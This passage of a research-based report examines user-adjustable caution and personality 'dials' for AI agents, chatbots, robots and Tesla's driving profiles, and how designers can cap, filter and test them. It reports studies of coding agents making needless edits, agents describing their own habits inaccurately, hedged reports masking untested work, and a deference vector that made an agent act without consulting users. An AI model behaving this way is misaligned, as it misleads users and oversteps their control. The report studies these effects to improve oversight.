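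- ask more questions before it acts
- run more tests before and after each change
- change less code, or none
- refuse more tasks
- work exactly as before but hedge more in its final report

An agent told to ask more questions takes up more of the user's time. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents stopped to ask a question in 6.8% of turns when writing code and 2.7% when reviewing it. Doubling the rate for writing code would mean roughly one question every seven turns, and many of the extra questions might not matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a more selective method, which looks for choices that would change what the program does and asks only about those the user has not already settled.

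Refusing a task avoids the harm that the task might have caused, but it leaves the work undone.

Hedging is the hardest to notice, because a report full of caveats looks careful even if the agent ran no extra tests. To find out whether it did, the user would have to check a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account of how it works may be wrong. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, asked 14 models to describe their usual behaviour on 23 aspects of everyday tasks, such as when they ask questions and whether they check their results. On average, the answers matched the models' most common behaviour on only 51% of these aspects, compared with 33% for random guessing.

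### When testing more and changing less conflict

Running a test and installing the software it needs are both actions, so an agent that tries to do less may also check its work less. Hwang and colleagues' search robot had a similar problem because it became safer partly by giving up sooner.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the program alone, although they could edit its tests and documentation. They made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

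The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or do nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

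GPT-5.4 mini made more needless changes when asked to reproduce the bug first than when given only the bug report. Reproducing a bug is a form of testing, so a user who asks an agent to be "more cautious" in order to get fewer changes could get more if the agent takes the phrase to mean "test more". Both models refrained from making changes much more often only when the instruction also said that doing nothing was acceptable.

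That instruction made the agents more likely to leave repairs half-finished. In 150 cases, a weaker model had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly, so the agent should have continued the work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program alone in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Permission to do nothing raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

The effect on successful repairs was smaller. Sonnet 4.6 fixed 9% of these bugs with the bug report alone and 6% with the longer instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the attempts it no longer made would probably have failed. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the longer instruction did not lower either model's success rate.

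Agents made needless changes more often when checking was harder. One version of the test left out the project's history and the ready-made testing set-up, so agents had to install software before they could run anything. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left correct code alone in 50% of cases in this version, down from 65%. An agent that avoided installing software out of caution would put itself in a similar position.

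More reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the models learned to favour action because most of their training tasks required a change to the code. Newer models may have less of this bias, but users would still need to say which kind of caution they want.

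### A risk dial in a lottery game

A simple gamble makes caution much easier to measure. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) ran 40 agents on Llama 3.3 70B and offered them a choice between 50 tokens of play money for certain and an even chance of winning a prize or nothing. The size of the prize varied, and the gamble was worth more on average only when the prize exceeded 100 tokens.

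The researchers raised the prize gradually and recorded the switching point, the prize at which agents began to prefer the gamble. A lower switching point means a greater appetite for risk.

| Method | Approximate switching point |
|---|---|
| No steering | 125 tokens |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | no change |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 tokens |
| Prompt with examples of safe and risky choices | 97–101 tokens |
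| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 140 tokens |
| Two risk features, weaker steering | 75 tokens |
| Two risk features, stronger steering | 65–70 tokens |
| Steering along a probe's direction | within about 2 tokens of targets from 30 to 200 |

"Barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" produced extreme risk-seeking. Agents gave up a guaranteed 50 tokens for a gamble with a 25-token prize, worth 12.5 tokens on average. Adding examples did not give graded control either. The switching point hardly moved when the researchers varied the share of examples that chose the gamble from none to all.

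The most precise method used a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether it would choose the gamble. The method added the probe's direction to the activations and searched for the strength that produced each target switching point. This produced many levels of risk-taking that the words "barely" and "slightly" had not produced. It is good evidence that a finely graded dial can be useful, at least when developers can measure the behaviour and adjust the dial against it.

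The comparison gave the probe an advantage, though, because the researchers tuned its strength against the switching point and did not search for prompt wordings in the same way. None of their prompting methods stated the wanted threshold directly, as in "take the gamble if the prize is at least 75 tokens", which might have worked well. The evidence that features steer smoothly is also more limited, because the direct comparison with "barely" and "slightly" used only two strengths.

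Prompts did better on other tasks. In a game where agents accept or reject a share of 100 tokens, examples with written reasoning gradually raised the lowest acceptable offer from about 10 to 40. When agents had to think of uses for a brick, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised their creativity score by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, while steering features lowered it by 0.23. With the probe, raising the target creativity score from 3 to 9 raised the actual score only from about 4.0 to 8.2.

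A lottery choice is easier to steer than most real tasks because the agent knows the odds, chooses once between two options, and cannot reduce the risk by asking a question or running a test. A coding agent rarely knows the chance that an edit will break something, and much of its caution consists of finding out. Coding also has no single number, like the lottery's switching point, that could be used to adjust a caution dial.

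A lottery dial may not work for other risks. Fan and colleagues found that a creativity probe trained on bricks also worked for staplers, paperclips and bowls, but those tasks are much more alike than gambling and deleting files.

### Changing an agent's working habits

Song and colleagues studied tasks closer to everyday use, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's time on a tablet. They ran 18 models on 86 tasks, three times each, with an LLM playing the user. An LLM judge labelled each run on the 23 aspects of behaviour, or "axes". When a majority of human raters agreed on a label, the judge matched it 84% of the time.

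Models differed in how cautiously they handled missing information. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions to the user, while Qwen and Google models more often filled in the gaps without saying so. Song and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation before discovering that the plan assumes access to a car.

To see whether users could change such habits, the researchers picked each model's rarest behaviour on every axis and asked for it in the prompt. Averaged over the 23 axes, these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of runs in Gemma 4 31B and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller Gemma 4 12B. The results for the larger model were very uneven:

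| Axis | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative symbols | 16.5% | 98.4% |
| Guidance on next steps | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| Timing of web searches | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Handling of missing information | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Citing sources | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Describing the work as it goes | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Decorative symbols raise the average noticeably. Without them, the requested behaviours would have risen from about 3% to just under 20%. The rarest behaviours are also a hard test, and users might have more success asking for a little more of something the agent already does fairly often. Even so, an agent asked to handle missing information differently will usually not do so, and the user may not notice if they check only the result.

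These figures cover only the requested behaviour, so they don't show whether other habits changed too. In ordinary, unsteered runs, 53 of the 253 pairs of axes had a medium or strong association. But knowing the label on one axis reduced uncertainty about another by only 3.4% on average, so most habits seem fairly separate. This is weak evidence about side effects, because Ong and colleagues found that the links between behaviours under steering differed from those in ordinary replies.

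Training the model itself did not work better. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits differed most from its own. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the training method. Neither change was statistically significant.

### Steering a robot's plan

Robots can also fail to follow commands given in words. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering such a model's plan directly works better. The plan is a short list of numbers representing a decision, such as which object to pick up. A small network generates possible plans, and software can steer the network towards plans with a requested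 property before the robot moves.

In one simulated task, a robot faced two cubes and had to pick up the one requested. Opposite commands changed its choice by 0.54 when researchers steered the plan, but by only 0.02 when they gave the command through a system that reasons in words. When they sent conflicting commands through the two routes, the plan determined the choice in all 240 runs, so a spoken correction would not have changed which cube the robot chose.

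A related test varied how strongly the software pushed the plan. As the push grew, the share of runs that followed the request rose from 0.48, about chance with two cubes, to 0.94. Pushing on the movements instead gave no reliable gain. The strength setting controls how often the robot follows a request to choose one object over another, not how gently or quickly it moves, so the result is only indirect evidence about "more" and "less" commands.

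Steering the plan also made the robot worse at grasping a cube. It succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 50% when the command was given in words.

The comparison doesn't prove that words are a poor way to steer robots in general. The plan reached the robot's controller through a specially trained connection. When the researchers gave the word-based system a similar connection, it almost stopped grasping objects, so they could not compare the two systems on fully equal terms.

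Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, blame the labels used in training. Robot recordings usually come with a brief description of the task, such as "put the carrot in the pot", which does little to teach a model finer commands. They used other AI models to expand about 38,000 such labels into nearly two million commands, including "move left", "reach for the carrot" and instructions to grasp at a particular point in the image. On a real robot arm, systems built on the resulting model outperformed earlier ones. More detailed training commands may therefore fix part of the problem, but these specify what to do and where, not how cautiously to do it.

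Cercola and colleagues found that the training examples matter for plans too. In another simulated task, the scene largely predicted what the robot would do, so the robot had little need to use the plan, and opposite commands changed its choice by only 0.19. When the researchers then trained it on pairs of examples in which the same scene led to different choices, the effect rose to 0.65. By the same reasoning, a caution dial would need examples of the same situation handled with different degrees of caution. If every recording near a glass is slow and every other recording is fast, a robot can learn to respond to the glass and ignore the dial.

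### Combining words with a physical correction

People can also correct a robot by pushing it or turning its steering wheel. These corrections show how much to change, which "be careful" does not, but they often affect several things at once. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also changes the car's position in the lane and perhaps its distance from a puddle. A system that learns only from the movement may treat all of these changes as things the driver cares about.

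Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined the two kinds of correction. Their system keeps a weight for each feature of the drive, such as distance from cones, distance from puddles and speed. One language model decides which features the user's words concern. Another estimates how the weights should change and how clear the words are. The system then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + a × (change shown by the push) + b × (change suggested by the words)

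a = s / (ps + 1) and b = 1 / (ps + 1)

Here s is large when the words are vague, and p is large when the words are not about that feature. The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | p | s | a (push) | b (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature, clear words | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Relevant feature, vague words | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Irrelevant feature, vague words | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

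If the driver says "stay away from the cones", the weight for cones changes mainly because of the words, and the weight for lane position hardly changes. This limits side effects, at least for the features on the system's list. "Be careful" gives less protection because the language model may treat every nearby hazard as relevant. The push then determines most of the update and can change several weights again.

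In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the learned weights was 0.59 with the push alone, 0.30 when the words only selected which features to update, and 0.08 with the full method. The test used six phrasings, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone", and the error varied a lot between them, so the average doesn't show how well the vaguest phrase worked.

Abi Nader and colleagues also asked 15 non-experts to teach a simulated car by using a gaming wheel and spoken comments. The full method learned the intended driving more accurately than the push alone or a version that updated the weights from words only. Participants preferred the full method but did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. The researchers had shown everyone the driving style to teach, so the study did not test whether the system could learn a person's own idea of careful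 driving.

One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle. The method weighed the words against the movement, so it avoided the wrong update that the movement alone would have caused.

In these studies, it also took roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a spoken comment. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 40 to 80 metres before the comment affected its weights, whereas turning the wheel works immediately. The researchers expect faster models to bring the delay below a second.

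### Driving profiles on public roads

Tesla already offers drivers a dial for a system that acts. Its driver-assistance software, which requires constant supervision, has five speed profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes them in order from slowest to fastest:

- Sloth, the default, drives at or below the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
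- Standard matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster still, with more frequent lane changes.

Drivers move up or down the list with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. The profiles deliberately tie speed to lane changes, so a driver who chooses Hurry to go a little faster also gets more lane changes. The scroll wheel used to set the car's maximum speed relative to the speed limit, but it now selects a profile, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, which reproduces Tesla's release notes.

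Many owners want the separate speed setting back. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes complaints that the Standard profile is too fast and that Mad Max sometimes drives below the speed limit. It adds that the profiles can change considerably between software updates. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has indicated that the company does not plan to restore the old control and wants the car to learn drivers' preferences instead.

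In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, the fastest profile, after drivers wrote on social media that it could exceed the speed limit (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). The agency said that the human driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, it had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). That investigation covers the whole driving system, so those reports don't show that choosing a faster profile causes crashes.

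In Europe, the dispute is about whether drivers should have such settings at all. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on the European Commission and EU governments to reject two of FSD's speed-related functions before deciding whether to approve the system across the EU.

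## Limits, tests and warnings that designers can add

Removing a dial would remove its side effects, but people would still want different things from the same system. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) argue in *Steerable Chatbots* that developers train language models to suit an average user, and that many people struggle to describe their own preferences in a prompt. In their example, a woman on a low income wants to treat herself and asks a chatbot for a restaurant. The chatbot may suggest one with a Michelin star, while a dial already set towards "budget" would keep the suggestion within her means.

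OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats user control as a principle. It describes the assistant as a tool and aims to give users as much freedom to customise it as safety allows.

Dials may also be safer than leaving users to write their own prompts, because a developer can test a few settings in advance but not every prompt a user might write.

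### What users could and could not predict

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy and honesty. Their predictions were significantly off for 11 of 15 traits. People expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than it was, and less sycophantic.

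The predictions still correlated with the measured scores for every trait, so people had some idea of what their prompts would do but misjudged how large the effect would be. The scores came from the model's activations as it read the prompt, not from its replies. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their method of converting people's ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

Bo and colleagues had 14 people test a dial built from steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B. Participants planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with four versions of a chatbot. The first had no dial. The second had a slider from −100 to 100, for example from budget to luxury. In the third, people chose between pairs of sample replies, and the chatbot worked out a setting from their choices. The fourth adjusted the setting itself when users sounded dissatisfied. The table shows correlations.

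| Version | Replies and the user's stated preference | Replies and the dial's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.11 | no dial |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Choice between samples | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Automatic adjustment | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The version with sample replies matched people's preferences best, although its setting had almost no relation to what the chatbot recommended. Users seem to have corrected bad settings in conversation. One participant's choices produced a setting of −75, which strongly favoured budget gifts, so they had to keep asking for more luxurious ones.

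The slider's numbers confused some people. One participant pointed out that the chatbot might understand a preference differently from the user, and another doubted that people could use a slider correctly for anything more complex. Participants did not rate any dial significantly higher than plain prompting for satisfaction or sense of control. The study was small. It measured only the attribute on the dial, so it can't show whether people would have noticed if moving the slider towards luxury had also made the recommendations less accurate.

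### Capping the range

The simplest safeguard is to prevent users from choosing steering strengths that break the text. Bo and colleagues tried strengths from −30 to 30, found the range in which the preference grew without the text becoming much less natural, and limited the slider to that range.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, choose the limits with a formula. For every possible lower limit A and upper limit B, with zero between them, they calculate:

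loss = ½ × (gap between the score at A and the lowest score + gap between the score at B and the highest score) + 0.1 × (1 − average slope from A to B)

The best range has the smallest loss, so the score comes close to both extremes within it and rises steeply between them. For a power-seeking dial, the score stopped falling once the strength dropped below about −0.6, and it peaked at a strength of about 0.5. The team relabelled those two strengths −1 and 1, so that turning the dial up always meant more power-seeking.

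Researchers have also changed what the dial does to the activations. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every token's activation. If two tokens' activations are at 2 and 5 along the steering vector, a push of 3 moves them to 5 and 8. The changed version sets a position, such as 6, and moves both activations there. Setting the same position again changes nothing, so a repeated command can't overshoot.

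The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B favoured the desired answer when Ogasawara and colleagues turned each dial to its maximum.

| Method | Avoiding bias | Avoiding toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Push, no cap | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Push, capped | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Set position, capped | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |

Capping the push undid much of the damage, but the model still did worse on every test than it did with no steering, and only setting the position improved it.

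A cap chosen this way may still allow large side effects, because the formula accounts for only the labeled attribute. In Anthropic's test of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, steering with the gender bias feature increased age bias even within the usable range.

Capping each vector separately also doesn't limit their combined effect. Ogasawara and colleagues' vectors for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of 0.87, so pushing by 1 along each moves the activations 1.87 along the first, past a cap of 1.

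Limiting each dial to a few fixed positions keeps the number of combinations small. ChatGPT's four dials have three settings each, which makes 81 combinations, few enough for a developer to test them all. Users can't choose a setting in between, and the available settings still have side effects, but the developer can find out what they are.

### Changing the vector

Bhandari and colleagues found that making overlapping personality vectors perpendicular hardly reduced their side effects. Each vector's largest side effect, averaged over the five traits, fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points on a five-point scale in Llama 3 8B and from 2.6 to 2.2 in a Mistral model of the same size. After the adjustment, the intended changes averaged 3.1 points in Llama and 2.3 in Mistral, so the largest side effect was still about as big as the change the user would have asked for.

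The repair also seems to have made the text less fluent. When the model was steered towards more openness, fluency was about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 5.0 in the team's earlier work with unaltered vectors. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the overlap included something the model needs in order to write well.

Ogasawara and colleagues had more success by separating the dials differently. Their software splits the activations into an amount of each vector plus a remainder, then changes one amount and leaves the others alone. For example, if vector A is (1, 0) and vector B is (0.8, 0.6), activations of (2.6, 1.2) are 1 × A + 2 × B. Raising the amount of A to 3 gives (4.6, 1.2), which still contains exactly 2 × B.

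Across pairs of strongly overlapping vectors, separating the vectors and setting positions cut the influence of one dial on the other's attribute by about 45% compared with ordinary steering. Setting positions without separating the vectors cut it by at least as much on average, but the result then depended on which dial the software applied first.

They also tried to make Llama 2 7B less sycophantic without making it colder. The table shows how often the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer in two separate tests.

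| Steering | Sycophantic answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, separated vectors | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Separating the vectors recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model remained much colder than before. The researchers had designed the training examples to show one trait at a time, but they found hardly any that were warm without being sycophantic. Improving the examples might therefore help more than finding a better way to separate the vectors.

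Designers can also build vectors in sequence, deriving each new one from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, this produced stronger traits than combining separately built vectors, for the same loss of text quality.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the steering vector but change how they apply it. Many different changes to a model's activations can bring them equally close to the vector. Their method, COAST, looks for the change that disturbs the rest of the model least, giving more weight to disturbance in directions that the model uses heavily in ordinary text.

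Suppose that a heavily used direction has a weight of 9 and a rarely used one a weight of 1. COAST squares each change, multiplies it by the weight and adds the results:

- Changing the first direction by 0.2 and the second by 0.1 costs 9 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.37.
- Changing the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.3 costs 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.18.

The second change is larger overall but does less expected damage, so COAST would prefer it.

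Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters away from refusals. The steered models were nearly as accurate as the unsteered ones on six short tests. For the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simply adding a vector. COAST slowed the models by only 0.9% to 4%.

Most of this benefit probably doesn't come from the weights. A simpler method rotates the activations straight towards the vector and treats every direction alike. Compared with this method, COAST's average accuracy was between 0.25 percentage points lower and 0.33 points higher, and its steering success was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

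The weights also protect the directions the model uses often, which may not be the ones that matter most. Warnings about dangerous mixes of medicines are rare in ordinary text, so the directions behind them could get little protection. Developers can choose other weights, but they would have to know which directions to protect.

### Filtering commands before they act

A system can also predict whether a command will do harm and, if so, block it. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, built such a filter for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model. In their system, a second model monitors the scene and rewrites the instructions as the robot works. When a person took a green cube out of its bin, for instance, the second model changed the instruction so that the robot would put it back. New wording sometimes makes a robot fail at a task it would otherwise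 have completed, so the filter blocks rewrites that it predicts will do harm.

The filter uses conformal calibration, which sets a decision threshold from past mistakes:

1. The researchers train a predictor to estimate, from the first camera image and the task, how much rewriting will raise the robot's success rate.
2. They run the robot with and without rewriting in new scenes that neither the predictor nor the second model saw in training.
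3. They keep only the cases in which rewriting lowered the success rate, and note what the predictor had estimated for each.
4. They set the threshold so that only 10% of these harmful cases have estimates above it.
5. In use, the system rewrites instructions only if the estimate reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the robot follows the original instruction.

For example, if 90 of 100 harmful cases had estimates below 0.15, the threshold would be about 0.15. A predictor that is often too optimistic gets a higher threshold.

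| Share of cases in which the system rewrote instructions | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases, simulation | 38.92% | 9.31% |
| Other cases, simulation | 70.18% | 67.77% |
| Harmful cases, real robot | 61.11% | 2.22% |
| Other cases, real robot | 100% | 99.63% |

The filter blocked most harmful rewriting but little useful rewriting. Its effect on the robot's overall success was smaller. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of runs when the system always rewrote instructions, 75.0% with the uncalibrated predictor and 76.0% after calibration.

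The 10% limit is a share of harmful cases, not of all interventions. The simulation figures imply that about 30% of the system's interventions were harmful before calibration and about 10% afterwards. If harmful cases were more common, a larger share of interventions would be harmful even if the filter still met its limit.

The guarantee also holds only when new situations resemble those used for calibration. A user who pushes a dial to an unusual setting is likely to break that condition, and unusual settings are where the filter would be most useful.

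Jeong and colleagues could define harm as failing the task, but a developer applying this filter to a user's dial would need a separate measure for each side effect, such as lost accuracy or skipped tests. The filter also falls back on the original instruction. That is harmless when a second model suggested the change, but a user who asked for more caution needs to know that the system ignored the request.

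### Showing users what to expect

A warning leaves the decision to the user. Karny and colleagues built a preview that estimates a chatbot's personality before the first conversation. Their software takes the model's activations at the last token of the user's prompt and measures how far they lie along a vector for each trait:

score = (activations · trait vector) / length of trait vector

It then rescales the scores and draws them as a wheel where stronger traits stick out further. About half of the 80 participants saw the wheel.

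People rated the wheel's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7 on average and wanted to use it again. But they revised their prompts no more often than people without it, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. They also reported more trust in the chatbot, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. The increase in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the wheel may not have caused that gap. If it did, a preview could make people less careful without making them better informed.

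The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. One participant did get a useful warning from the wheel, which showed that their prompt had not made honesty a priority even though they had asked for it. The chatbot then gave them false information. The score for making things up was the least reliable, since the level requested in test prompts explained only 34% of its variation.

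Karny and colleagues suggest a standard label for chatbots, like the nutrition label on food. For a dial, a specific warning such as "Shorter answers may leave out corrections and examples" might work better than a wheel of traits. A developer could base the warning on measured side effects. Forecasts made without applying the vector are less reliable, because Ong and colleagues' forecasting method flagged only about a fifth of the largest effects.

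### Who sets the bounds

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse a request for help making a bomb. Most other policies are defaults that can be overridden. For example, the chatbot should generally mock a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse.

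The document changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October that covered human oversight and personalisation.

Ranking instructions by authority works when the user asks for something that a rule covers. A request for more warmth doesn't conflict with any safety rule, so the model should grant it. If the warmer model then agrees with a false belief about medicine, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest it might, the user has weakened a protection without asking for that. The ranking doesn't apply to a steering vector, because the vector adds no instruction for the model to compare with the rules.

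The problem could be worse in agents. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for steering five traits in a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. The vector for risk calibration changed the model's autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but its risk calibration by only 0.40. A company that banned users from changing autonomy but offered them a risk dial would still let them change autonomy through that dial.

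Even a vector meant to increase deference made the model defer less. Without steering, 78% of the model's 67 tool calls were questions to the user. With the vector, only 16% of 87 calls were, and the model searched the web and ran code instead. A user who turned up deference to stay in charge would have been consulted less often.

A rule about results would close this gap better than a list of forbidden dials. For example, a company could ban any setting that raises the rate of wrong medical answers by more than one percentage point or makes an agent delete files without asking. Such a rule covers every dial, whatever its label, but it only works if someone measures the results.

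### Testing a dial before release

Designers could start from OpenAI's existing tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite that measures how well models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty, factual accuracy and risky requests. A developer would need to run tests like these at every available setting, because a model that does well at the default may do badly at others.

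Side effects can be hard to detect, as Hahm and colleagues showed by training a model on documents about invented characters to link one behaviour to another. This training hardly changed the model's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. Further training towards the behaviour in the documents, such as a love of owls, brought out the character's other behaviour in 49% to 93% of answers. Training towards a similar behaviour, such as a love of cats, brought it out in at most 10%. Testing the model's general ability, or a control for a similar behaviour, would probably have missed the problem.

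The test questions also need to resemble the situations in which side effects appear. Tests of a warmth dial should include users who are sad or who state a false belief, since warm models made more errors with both. Tests of a concision dial should include questions with a false premise that the answer has to correct. Developers should also test whether the model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, because a setting that blocks more dangerous requests may block more harmless ones too.

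Tests of an agent have to cover its actions as well as its final report. The developer could give it the same tasks at each setting and count the questions it asks, the tests it runs, the files it changes and the actions it can't undo. If users can repeat "more cautious" without limit, the developer should repeat it too, until the setting reaches its cap or the behaviour stops changing.

Finding rare failures takes many test runs. If a dial causes a serious error 1% of the time, testers have about a 37% chance of missing it in 100 runs and about a 5% chance in 300. Running 300 tests at each of ChatGPT's 81 dial combinations would take 24,300 runs, which is feasible for short chats but expensive for agents that work for hours. A developer could test single dials and their extremes thoroughly, sample the other combinations, and withdraw any setting that fails.

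The developer should next test the settings with people, using the wording they will see on the menu. Before using a setting, participants would say what they expect it to change and what they expect to stay the same, and the developer would compare their answers with the measured effects. The developer would have to repeat the behavioural tests whenever it replaces the underlying model or changes the model's default personality, because "more" would then be relative to a different baseline.
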